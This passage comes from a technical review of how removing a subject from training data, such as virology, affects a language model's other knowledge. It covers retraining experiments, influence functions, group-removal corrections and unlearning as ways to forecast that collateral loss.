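| Sentences that name the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without random sentences that name no tested subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |
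| No Persian text at all (the original English model) | n/a | 26.0% |

The random-removal control makes it possible to split the effect of removing all sentences that name a subject into two parts:

change in accuracy = [random removal − complete text] + [targeted removal − random removal]

With the figures in the table, this is 0.6 − 14.8 = −14.2 points. The loss therefore came from which sentences were missing, not from how much text was. The control may slightly understate the effect of having less text, because Oji and colleagues kept every sentence that named a tested subject or object, and those sentences then made up a slightly larger share of the remaining text. A developer could use the same control to measure collateral loss, by comparing a model's knowledge of immunology after a virology filter with its knowledge of immunology after a random removal of the same size.

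Removing only the sentences that name both subject and object lowered the score by 6.6 points, less than half the loss from removing every sentence that names the subject. The remaining knowledge could have come from English or from Persian text that the search missed. Oji and colleagues argue that much of it came from Persian, because the model still got right in Persian 30.1 percent of the facts it got wrong in English. Removing every sentence that names the subject lowered this figure to 24.4 percent, almost exactly the score of the model with no Persian training. They suggest that the model had linked subjects and objects mentioned in separate sentences of the same document.

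English text also contributed to the model's accuracy in Persian. Even after the removal of all sentences naming the subjects, the model answered questions in Persian correctly for 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4 percent of those it did not. Its accuracy was close to guessing for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text and about 50 percent for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million. A filter that deletes English virology papers but misses those in other languages may therefore remove less knowledge than one would expect from English counts.

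The neutral sentences, which kept a subject's name but contained no information about it, appear to have done more harm than deletion. But when Oji and colleagues phrased the test as questions and answers instead of statements to complete, the model trained on neutral sentences did 2.9 points better than the one trained with deletions.

The measured loss also depended on the test. Removing the sentences that name the subject caused a loss of 19.2 points, instead of 14.2, when the test used randomly drawn wrong answers. The loss varied by kind of fact too. Accuracy on which country a city is the capital of fell from 96 to 48 percent, while accuracy on where people died did not fall, because the model had not learned those facts even from the complete text.

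Oji and colleagues did not remove some very common subjects because doing so would have distorted the corpus. Removing Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have taken out about 6 percent of all tokens. They also trained only one model on each version of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found that training usually went similarly, but some runs were outliers. The 0.6-point difference between the complete text and the random removal is too small to mean anything, but the 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

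### Training with names hidden

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to train a model that learned almost no facts about named people, places and organisations. They replaced the names in the training text with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might become "PERSON74 was born in GPE12", where GPE stands for a country, state or city. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model could follow a story without learning who it was about. Their software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names.

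In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell from 34.1 to 2.9 percent. In a control that hid random tokens at the same rate, it fell only to 28.7 percent. The names in the test questions were normally also hidden, which alone would stop a model from recalling a fact, but the reported accuracy was still 2.9 percent with the names restored.

Cohen and colleagues also hid only some of the names. Accuracy was 20.9 percent with half hidden and 9.0 percent with three quarters hidden. Forecasters may not be able to use these results to estimate lost accuracy from lost mentions, because the low scores may have another cause. If the same share of names was hidden in the test questions, a model that had lost no knowledge would score about 17 and 9 percent because it could not tell whom the questions were about.

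Training without names did not reduce the models' other abilities overall. When given a passage containing the answer, these models averaged 48.1 percent on four tests, against 43.1 percent for ordinary models. On three tests of common sense, they averaged 60.8 against 55.6 percent. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, a 1-billion-parameter model trained without names scored 65.8 against 64.4 percent, although it did worse at telling apart the meanings of a word. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) similarly reports that models that look facts up in a database, and whose training ignores the loss on the facts themselves, understand language about as well as ordinary models.

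Two features of the tests make this result less reassuring for a developer. Cohen and colleagues trained each model further on examples of every task before testing it, which could have repaired some damage, and they supplied helpful context in the common sense tests. More importantly, hiding names is very different from removing a scientific subject. Words like "antibody" and "virus" were not among the kinds of names they hid, so most of the biology in the text would have remained. The experiment shows that a model can learn to read and reason without remembering much about particular people and places, but not that it can lose virology and keep immunology.

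### When counts overstate or understate a loss

These experiments confirm that documents naming both the subject and the object of a fact help a model learn it, but they also show that a forecast based only on those documents can be badly wrong. In the Persian study, the first removal left no sentence naming both the subject and the object of a tested fact, so a forecaster counting such sentences would have expected the model to lose all the facts. If losing them all means scoring 32.4 percent, as the model did without any sentences naming the subject, the forecast drop would have been 14.2 points, more than twice the actual 6.6. In the experiments of Nadkarni and colleagues, the same reasoning would have predicted a fall to the majority baseline, which is 30.7 to 66.5 points too low. Sindlinger and colleagues also found a drop of only three to four points after removing the sentences that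 supported a set of facts.

The same counts can also understate a loss. Once no document names both subject and object, the count is zero, but in both studies accuracy dropped again when researchers removed documents that named only one of them. This supports the suspicion, raised by Christoph and colleagues' results, that a virology filter could damage an immunology fact without changing its co-occurrence count.

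Grammar, like facts, can have indirect support in the training data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) reports that models can learn some grammatical rules from sentences that a search for the relevant construction would miss. In its experiments, removing the most influential of these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

A forecaster could account for indirect support by separately counting the documents that mention both terms and those that mention only one. It is hard to decide how much weight to give each kind. A document about antibodies that never mentions B cells probably provides much less support than one that explains how B cells make them, but there are usually far more such documents. The weights would have to come from calibration runs, and retraining takes a lot of compute. The retraining tests in *Where's the Indirect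 Evidence?* took about 5,700 GPU hours, even though the models were trained on only around 100 million tokens or fewer.

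## Influence functions as a forecast of removal: the theory

Retraining shows what a removal does, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every subject that a developer might filter. Influence functions estimate the effect with less compute, using the gradients of a model already trained on the full corpus. For instance, they can estimate how the model's loss on immunology would have differed without the virology documents. Unlike co-occurrence counts, this method doesn't require anyone to choose names to search for, so it can in principle include indirect support that the counts miss.

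### The formula

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. Once it has found them, the documents are in balance, because any small move that lowers the loss on some of them raises it equally on others. Removing a document upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until the remaining documents balance again. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, estimate the effect on another text, the query, from three quantities:

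1. The gradient of the removed document's loss, gᵢ, is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The document kept the parameters from moving this way, so without it they drift in this direction.
2. The curvature, H, describes how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is strong, the remaining documents soon stop the drift. Where it is weak, the parameters move further. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of the curvature, H⁻¹, and dividing by N gives the estimated shift.
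3. The gradient of the query's loss, g_q, converts that shift into a change in loss on the query.

Together they give the influence formula:

score of document i for query q = (1/N) × g_q · H⁻¹gᵢ

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the document raises the loss on the query, so the document was helping. Zhu and Cangelosi use the opposite sign because they score the effect of giving a document more weight.

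Suppose a model has a single parameter and 1,000 training documents. The removed document's gradient is −2, the query's gradient is −3, and the curvature is 4. The parameter shifts by −2 / (4 × 1,000) = −0.0005, and the score is −3 × −0.0005 = 0.0015. Both losses fall as the parameter rises, so removing the document lowers the parameter and slightly raises the query's loss.

### From one document to a whole subject

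To forecast collateral loss, the forecaster takes a set of immunology passages as the query and adds up the scores of all the documents in the forget set F:

forecast change in L(j) = sum of score(i, j) over all documents i in F

If 40,000 virology documents have an average score of 0.0000005, their scores add up to 0.02, and the forecast is that removing them will raise the loss on immunology by 0.02. If the total were negative, the forecast would be that immunology improves.

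Once every document has a score for immunology, a developer can compare forget sets by adding up the scores of the documents in each one. A developer who plans to replace the virology documents with other text can subtract the new documents' scores from the total. For a single forget set, it is quicker to add up the gradients of its documents first and apply the formula once. This requires an estimate of the curvature and gradients only for the forget set, which may be a tiny part of the corpus.

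The sum forecasts the damage from filtering, but not any extra damage from an unlearning algorithm. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that even exact influence scores can rank documents differently depending on whether the counterfactual is full retraining or a small update to the finished model.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with p parameters, H is a p × p matrix. With a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

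The simplest way to avoid this problem is to leave out the curvature and score documents by gradient similarity, g_q · gᵢ. TracIn sums these products over several checkpoints. The scores can rank documents, but without the curvature, their sum over a set of documents no longer estimates a change in loss.

Gradients also take up a lot of storage. For a model with a billion parameters, storing one for each of the 97 million web pages that Gu and colleagues indexed would take about 190 petabytes at two bytes per number. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) recommends compressing each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Compressed to 2,048 numbers each, the same gradients would take about 400 gigabytes. TrackStar, a method designed for pretraining corpora, combines compression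 with a curvature correction and then scales every gradient to the same length. This stops documents with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also discards the gradients' original lengths, which are needed to predict the size of a loss.

K-FAC approximates the curvature by ignoring interactions between layers and describing each layer with two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have some 280 trillion entries. The two K-FAC matrices have about 17 million each. A refinement called EK-FAC measures more accurately how strong the curvature is in each direction. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer EK-FAC to LiSSA, an older iterative method that often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation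 as a gradient.

All these methods still need a gradient for every document they score. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 GPU hours to extract compressed gradients for about 270,000 training examples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, 97 million documents of similar length would take about 8,000 GPU hours.

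### Assumptions about the trained model

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this is unrealistic for modern networks because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different sets of parameters may fit the data equally well.

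H has no inverse if the curvature is zero in some direction, and if the curvature is negative, the formula predicts a shift the wrong way. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping makes the inverse stable but shrinks the estimated shift, by half in a direction where the curvature and the damping are both 0.01.

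Bae, Ng and colleagues measured how much these departures matter (*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, 2022). They trained several kinds of model, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the estimates with actual retraining. The estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. For five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12.

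The researchers traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can end in a different low-loss region. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones. If the original model has not finished training, further training changes it even when no data is removed. This last cause contributed most in a small language model.

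The estimates agreed much better with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99. To compute it, they start from the trained model and raise its loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training data. This is closer to unlearning with a penalty for damaging the retain set than to filtering. Influence estimates might therefore forecast damage from that kind of unlearning better than damage from filtering, although Bae and colleagues did not test this.

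Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offer another reason for the poor match with retraining in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the model so little that random variation between training runs can hide the effect. They argue that a forecast should describe the range of models that retraining might produce, and that checking it takes many runs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the effect of reweighting an example throughout training, even when the loss has many minima. But the proof assumes that training runs for a long time, uses shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, which is not how developers usually train language models.

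Removing data can also change how much retrained models vary. In one small experiment, removing one training example hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Filtering out virology may likewise make the resulting loss on immunology harder to predict, even if the average loss stays the same.

### Following the training run

Another approach, unrolled differentiation, traces each document's effect through training, so it doesn't have to assume that the model has finished training. If a document had counted for slightly less, the parameters would have been slightly different after the step that used it, and this difference would have grown or shrunk at every later step. Researchers calculate its final size by differentiating through the whole run. This usually predicts the results of retraining better than influence functions do, but takes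 more compute.

As a compromise, SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, so it needs gradients and curvature estimates from several checkpoints rather than every step.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the effect exactly by working backwards from the query loss through every training step to the weight of each document. This requires the model's state at every step. Storing every state would take too much space, so the method saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the steps between them as needed (*GUILD*, 2026). In one test, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training images for a small image classifier. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was similarly high for a language model during fine-tuning.

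These results come from an easier version of the problem, in which retraining uses the same starting parameters and data order as the original run, so only the removed data differs. A new random seed can greatly change the influence of individual documents. *f-INE* (2025) reports that an example got a high influence score when the model saw it early in training and a much lower one when the model saw it later. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores from several seeds, but each seed needs its own training run. MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights have small, regular effects. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so a developer may have to modify the recipe first.

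Working back through training takes about as much compute as training itself, and the basic method does this once for every query. However, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. One pass could therefore cover the average loss on a thousand immunology passages and forecast how removing any possible forget set would change it. Retraining without virology shows the damage to every subject, but only for that forget set. MAGIC therefore saves compute mainly when a developer is comparing many forget sets and cares about only a few harmless subjects.

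### Datamodels and how to test a forecast

A datamodel, which needs no gradients, is a linear formula that predicts the query loss from which examples were included in training. Researchers fit it by training many models on random subsets of the data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used a simple related method. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 short questions and answers. They measured the influence of one record on another as the average loss on the second record in models trained without the first, minus the average in models trained with it.

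Nobody could do this for every document in a pretraining corpus, but a developer could treat whole subjects as the examples. A linear formula for 20 subjects has 21 numbers to fit, one for each subject plus a constant, so it needs at least 21 training runs, probably of small models.

| Method | Main cost for a large corpus | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per document, at each checkpoint used | Rankings of documents for any subject |
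| K-FAC or EK-FAC | One gradient per document, plus fitting the curvature | Any forget set and any subject |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature at several checkpoints | Any forget set and any subject |
| MAGIC | About one extra training run per subject | Any forget set |
| Datamodel | Many training runs on different subsets | Any subject, and any forget set made from the units varied |
| Retraining | One training run per forget set | Any subject |

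Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of equal size from the training data, compute the rank correlation between the forecast and actual losses for each query, and average it over the queries. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the score measures only how well a method forecasts the average effect of a removal, not its effect on the variation between training runs.

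### When many documents go at once

The influence formula describes a very small change in a document's weight, but removing a subject takes out thousands of documents completely. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) examines whether the estimate stays accurate for such a large change. An average is the simplest model that shows what goes wrong.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on each data point x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the average of the points, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. There are 100 points with an average of 0, so θ = 0. If a developer removes k points whose average is 1, the formula predicts that θ will shift by −k/100. But the remaining 100 − k points add up to −k, so the true shift is −k/(100 − k).

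| Points removed | Forecast shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.0101 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.111 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −1.0 |
| 90 | −0.90 | −9.0 |

The forecast is wrong because it uses the curvature of the full data, which includes the contribution of the removed points. Without them, each remaining point has more weight in determining θ. The true shift is the forecast divided by the fraction of points that remain.

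The size of this error depends on how much of the curvature the removed documents supply in the directions that affect immunology, not on their share of the whole corpus. The error can therefore be large even though virology made up a quarter of one percent of the text in Roland and colleagues' experiment. A language model has many parameters, and few documents bear on any particular fact. If a filter removes 1,400 of the 2,000 documents that determine what a model learns about antibodies, the forecast is too small by a factor of about 3.3, by the same arithmetic.

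Redundant documents cause a different error. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model's loss on that fact is 0.1 with both in the corpus, 0.2 with one, and 5.0 with neither. Removing either document alone raises the loss by 0.1, so adding the two effects predicts a rise of 0.2 from removing both, but the actual rise is 4.9. Better gradient or curvature estimates would not fix this, because the sum is wrong even when retraining measures each document's effect exactly. The influence formula gives each document a low score because the gradient of the loss on a document is close to zero when the model already predicts it well.

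Meeus and colleagues measured such an effect. Their data included sets of five records with the same question and nearly identical answers. Training on a record lowered the loss on it by an average of 1.410 if it was unique, but by only 0.495 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers more accurately than the unique ones. The reduction in loss for near-duplicated records did not fall to zero, perhaps because each model was trained on only half of the records and so, on average, on two of the other four copies.

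Summed influence scores overestimate the benefit of adding near-duplicates, even though they underestimate the damage from removing them all. Two copies of a new document may each look valuable, but the second adds little once the first is in the corpus. This is why Tailor and colleagues describe summed scores as counting near-duplicates too often.

A good linear datamodeling score can hide both problems. If a forecaster removes random groups of 50 points from the average above, every forecast shift is exactly half the true one, so the forecasts rank the groups perfectly. When researchers remove a random 1 percent of a corpus, they remove both copies of a duplicated document only about once in 10,000 trials, while a subject filter is likely to remove both.

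### Corrections for groups

Heo and colleagues proposed a correction in May 2026. The standard formula treats the query loss as a straight line around the current parameters, and their version adds its curvature. With u_S for the sum of H⁻¹gᵢ over the removed documents, and H_q for the curvature of the query loss, the extra term is:

interaction term = u_S · H_q u_S / (2N²)

Multiplying this out gives a term for every pair of removed documents. A pair raises the forecast loss if both documents shift the parameters in similar ways, as far as the query is concerned, and lowers it if their shifts are opposite.

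In the example of the average, a harmless query at x = 0 already has minimal loss, so its gradient is zero and the standard formula predicts no damage from any removal. When the developer removes 10 points, the loss rises by 0.0062, and the interaction term predicts 0.005. When the developer removes 50, the loss rises by 0.5, but the term predicts only 0.125 because it still relies on an underestimate of how far the average shifts.

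Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and small model, including logistic regression and image classifiers. They formed groups of 400 similar examples (100 for the smallest dataset) and retrained from scratch without each group. The correction improved the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. In some of the harder cases, the plain sum had shown almost no correlation. These gains concern only the ranking of groups of equal size.

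The interaction term may not help with the two documents that state the same fact. If the model already predicts both well, their gradients are close to zero, and so is any term built from them. Tailor and colleagues instead score a group by how much more uncertain the model's prediction would be without it. This score can be low for either document alone and high for the pair. But it measures uncertainty rather than loss, and the exact version takes a lot of computation because it depends on all the remaining data. Their faster version uses only the selected documents, so it can't reflect whether another copy remains in the corpus.

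Choi, Heo and colleagues address the underestimated shift in *Groups Don't Move as One* (October 2026). They subtract the curvature supplied by the removed examples, which gives exactly the right answer for the average. They also cluster the removed examples and scale each cluster's contribution separately. One cluster may help the query while another harms it, leaving a plain sum close to zero, and the two may need different adjustments.

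Using two clusters instead of one improved accuracy, measured by R squared, in all three settings tested. R squared rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression on pictures of dogs and fish with 30 percent of the data removed, from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image classifier with 1 percent removed, and from 0.993 to 0.995 for a small network for handwritten digits with 10 percent removed. The single-cluster correction was already more accurate than the plain sum in all three settings.

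These figures are high partly because Choi and colleagues compared their forecasts with the PBRF rather than with retrained models, which left out the main causes of error that Bae and colleagues had found. Choi and colleagues also removed random groups of examples, whereas a virology filter removes documents that resemble one another.

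## Tests of attribution against retrained models

An influence score predicts the behavior of a model that nobody has trained, so checking the prediction requires training that model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses the two standard tests. The linear datamodeling score uses models retrained without random subsets of the training data. Counterfactual retraining removes the examples with the highest scores and measures how much worse the retrained model is. Only the linear datamodeling score tests the predictions themselves, because a method can pass counterfactual retraining by finding examples that matter while being wrong about how much damage their removal will do.

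### Forecasts for random subsets

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four attribution methods in the same setting. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. They checked how well each method predicted the retrained models' losses on 50 test passages.

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Linear correlation with retraining |
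|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.21 |

With a linear correlation of 0.30, EK-FAC's forecasts would explain only about 9 percent of the variation in the losses, even after the best possible rescaling, compared with about 96 percent for MAGIC's. But the test used the same easier set-up as Ilyas and Engstrom, in which only the data differs between runs. The two methods at the bottom of the table would be the easiest for developers to apply to a pretraining corpus.

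For large models, researchers often compare one attribution method with another instead of retraining. Heo, Rosser and Kim developed a way to compress stored gradients and tested it against retraining on GPT-2. Retraining models of 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for those they measured how closely the compressed scores matched the rankings from uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, the compression settings that agreed best with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining best. This makes EK-FAC a reasonable standard for judging compression, but agreement with it does not show that a method predicts the results of retraining well. If EK-FAC's own correlation with retraining is about 0.26, a method that reproduced its scores exactly would have the same correlation.

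### Removing the text with the highest scores

Quirke and colleagues also ran a removal test on a biosecurity benchmark. They took a 7-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had filtered its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a forget set that accompanies the benchmark. They used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on the benchmark loss, then repeated the fine-tuning without the top-scoring 10 percent. The loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10 percent.

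The scores clearly identified tokens that mattered more than most. However, Quirke and colleagues compared these tokens only with random ones, and choosing tokens by subject with a simple classifier might have produced much of the same difference. They did not report whether the scores added up to roughly 0.062, or what happened to the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes a more thorough removal test, on grammar instead of facts. The researchers trained five models of 67 million parameters on the same Wikipedia sentences, with different starting parameters. They studied 15 grammatical rules, such as the one that makes "that grocery store" correct and "that grocery stores" wrong. For each rule, they proceeded as follows:

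1. They scored every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for correct over incorrect sentences.
2. They set aside the sentences that a hand-written filter had matched as direct examples of the rule.
3. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.
4. They retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs that had played no part in the scoring.

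As a control, they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every rule in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across the rules, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as most similar in wording to the sentence pairs used in the scoring.

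Five rules had enough direct examples for the researchers to remove 60,000 of those instead. This did less damage than removing 60,000 influential sentences that the filter had not matched. The comparison is uneven because the researchers removed between 13 and 87 percent of the direct examples, depending on the rule, and the model could still learn the rule from the rest. Even so, the result shows how much a forecaster could miss by counting only sentences that contain a construction. For every rule, direct examples made up no more than about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the whole corpus.

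Many of the influential sentences had a related structure. One test required the model to choose "themselves" over "herself" when a clause separated the word from its subject. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was among the most influential, and it has the same agreement but a different phrase in between. Other influential sentences were direct examples containing words not on the filter's list.

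The models lost most on the rules they had learned least well. The rank correlation between a rule's original accuracy and the extra loss was −0.78. Among the exceptions was a rule about the word "only", on which the models originally scored 82 percent but lost 42 points more than after a random removal. A forecaster could therefore use a model's original accuracy only as a rough guide to how fragile an ability is.

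The researchers warn that their experiment does not show that influence scores predict the size of a loss. They divided each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's gradient, so the sum of the scores was no longer an estimate of the change in loss.

### Looking for known facts and constructions

Sindlinger and colleagues chose an item of knowledge, removed the training text that should teach it, and retrained the model to confirm that the knowledge had depended on that text. They then checked whether influence scores for the original model, trained on all the text, identified what they had removed. Their models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

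Removal usually worked for grammar. After training on 5.6 billion tokens, the model chose correctly 86 percent of the time on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. When trained without the sentences that use such words properly, it scored 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the larger models, accuracy on three of the four constructions fell to about chance or below. The exception was the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Even small models learned this rule easily, and the filter may not have removed every example of it.

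Removing facts had a much smaller effect on accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose subject and object were named together at least ten times in the corpus, and counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in three different wordings. For each fact the full model knew, they removed every sentence that named both the subject and the object, as well as sentences that named just one, unless that name appeared 30,000 times or more. Accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for one trained on Wikipedia.

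These small drops in accuracy are the net result of much larger losses and gains. Sindlinger and colleagues report how many known facts each model lost, and one can calculate from the accuracies how many it gained.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known to the full model | about 113 | about 660 |
| Lost after the removal | 52 | 261 |
| Gained after the removal | about 30 | about 160 |
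| Change in accuracy | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |

The models failed on 40 to 46 percent of the facts they had previously gotten right, but gains on other facts offset more than half of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some questions became easier because a competing answer had disappeared. If the training data contains little about Warsaw, the model is less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and more likely to answer "Prague". A virology filter could similarly improve immunology scores by making wrong answers less likely, without the model learning any more immunology.

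Some of the gains and losses may be random variation. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the text, and the data order differed between the full and filtered models. Even a second model trained on the full text would have gotten a slightly different set of facts right. Without such a model, or one trained with random sentences removed, it is impossible to tell how many of the 52 or 261 losses were caused by the filtering.

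They then tested attribution on the knowledge that had disappeared. For each test item, they ranked the training sentences by how much more each influenced the right answer than a wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed text. The table shows the best result for the largest Common Corpus model and for the Wikipedia model.

| Knowledge | Share of the top ten that belonged to the removed text |
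|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently weakest. BM25 found the sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly, since matching those words is enough. It did worse than influence scores on facts, because subtracting the score for the wrong answer left only the right answer's name as the search query.

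The scores may be right despite the low figures for facts, because a sentence counted as a hit only if it named both the subject and the object. In the Wikipedia model, 19 percent of K-FAC's top-ten sentences did so, while 66 percent named just one of the two. Nadkarni and colleagues had already found that documents with only one of the names help a model learn a fact. But 22 percent of the top-ten sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on a step that scales all gradients to the same length and so gives very short texts too much weight. They did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, which would have shown how many of the apparent misses supported the fact.

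### When the effect is measured

The measured effect of a text can also depend on how much later in training researchers test the model. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, followed the effect of a single passage through training. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using four versions of the data for each of eight random seeds. The versions differed in only one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. In three versions, that sequence contained a 194-token passage that described a real person, described an invented person, or consisted of random characters. The fourth version was unaltered.

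Fifty steps later, each group of models predicted the passage it had been trained on better than the other group did. The difference in loss was 0.039 for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the passage about the real one. Both differences had the same direction in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect either.

The evidence of fading is good for only one of the passages. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025, so it would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.039. For the real person, the difference had to be 0.079 to have the same chance of detection. That is nearly twice the original effect, so the passage may have had a lasting effect that the experiment was too imprecise to detect. These comparisons were also exploratory and not part of Speck and Shepard's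 preregistered plan.

The losses that Nadkarni and colleagues measured after retraining short stretches might likewise have faded by the end of training. A method that scores documents using the finished model could assign almost no influence to a passage that had a clear effect earlier. Both results would be right because they describe different points in training, so a forecast has to specify which point it is for. A subject filter removes virology from the whole of training, including the final steps, so its effects need not fade as those of a single early passage might.

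Comparing the altered models only with unaltered ones could have been misleading. At the end of training, models trained on one passage differed from the unaltered models by 0.052 in loss on the other passage, which they had not been trained on. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to a drift that all the altered runs shared. To avoid mistaking the drift for learning, they compared models trained on different passages with each other.

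A forecaster also cannot use the distance between two models' parameters to measure damage. The final distance between the altered models and their unaltered counterparts was 44 percent of the distance between models with different seeds, and it was almost the same whether the sequence contained prose or random characters.

### Unlearning in place of retraining

Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by comparing it with a retrained one. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) instead use unlearning to estimate the effect of retraining without part of the data. They wanted to know which group of training images, such as horses or cars, contributed most to a picture made by an image generator. They unlearned each group in turn and measured how much less probable the picture became, using a standard approximation to its probability. They then retrained the generator without each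 group in turn to obtain the correct ranking of the groups. The table shows the results for 2,048 generated pictures and ten groups.

| Method | Same top group as retraining | Rank correlation over all ten groups | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 72.7% | 0.27 | 2 hours |
| DAS (gradient-based) | 71.6% | 0.27 | 35 hours |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 0.25 | Under a minute |
| TRAK (gradient-based) | 11.8% | 0.03 | 31 hours |
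| Retraining | n/a | n/a | 208 hours |

Unlearning took about a hundredth of the time of retraining and usually found the right top group. Murata and colleagues emphasise the top of the ranking because it matters most for questions such as which artists to compensate. For side effects, the rest of the ranking matters more. The top group for a picture of a horse is presumably horses in most cases, and removing horses is meant to damage horse pictures. Damage to the same picture from removing deer would be a side effect, but every method did poorly on the full ranking.

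The unlearning procedure may hide collateral loss. To stop the model from forgetting too much, it penalises changes to the model's predictions on the remaining images. Retraining without deer involves no such penalty, so it could reduce accuracy on horses in a way that does not show up in the unlearned model.

Image similarity did almost as well as unlearning over the full ranking, although it needs only a separate embedding model and no access to the generator's parameters. It fell further behind in a second experiment, on artistic styles. Unlearning agreed with retraining on the top style for 45.6 percent of pictures and had a rank correlation of 0.24, compared with 33.8 percent and 0.12 for similarity. Murata and colleagues made each comparison model in that experiment by fine-tuning an existing generator, Stable Diffusion, on every style but one, rather than training from scratch, so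 the model may already have learned something about the missing style.

### Judging attribution by decisions

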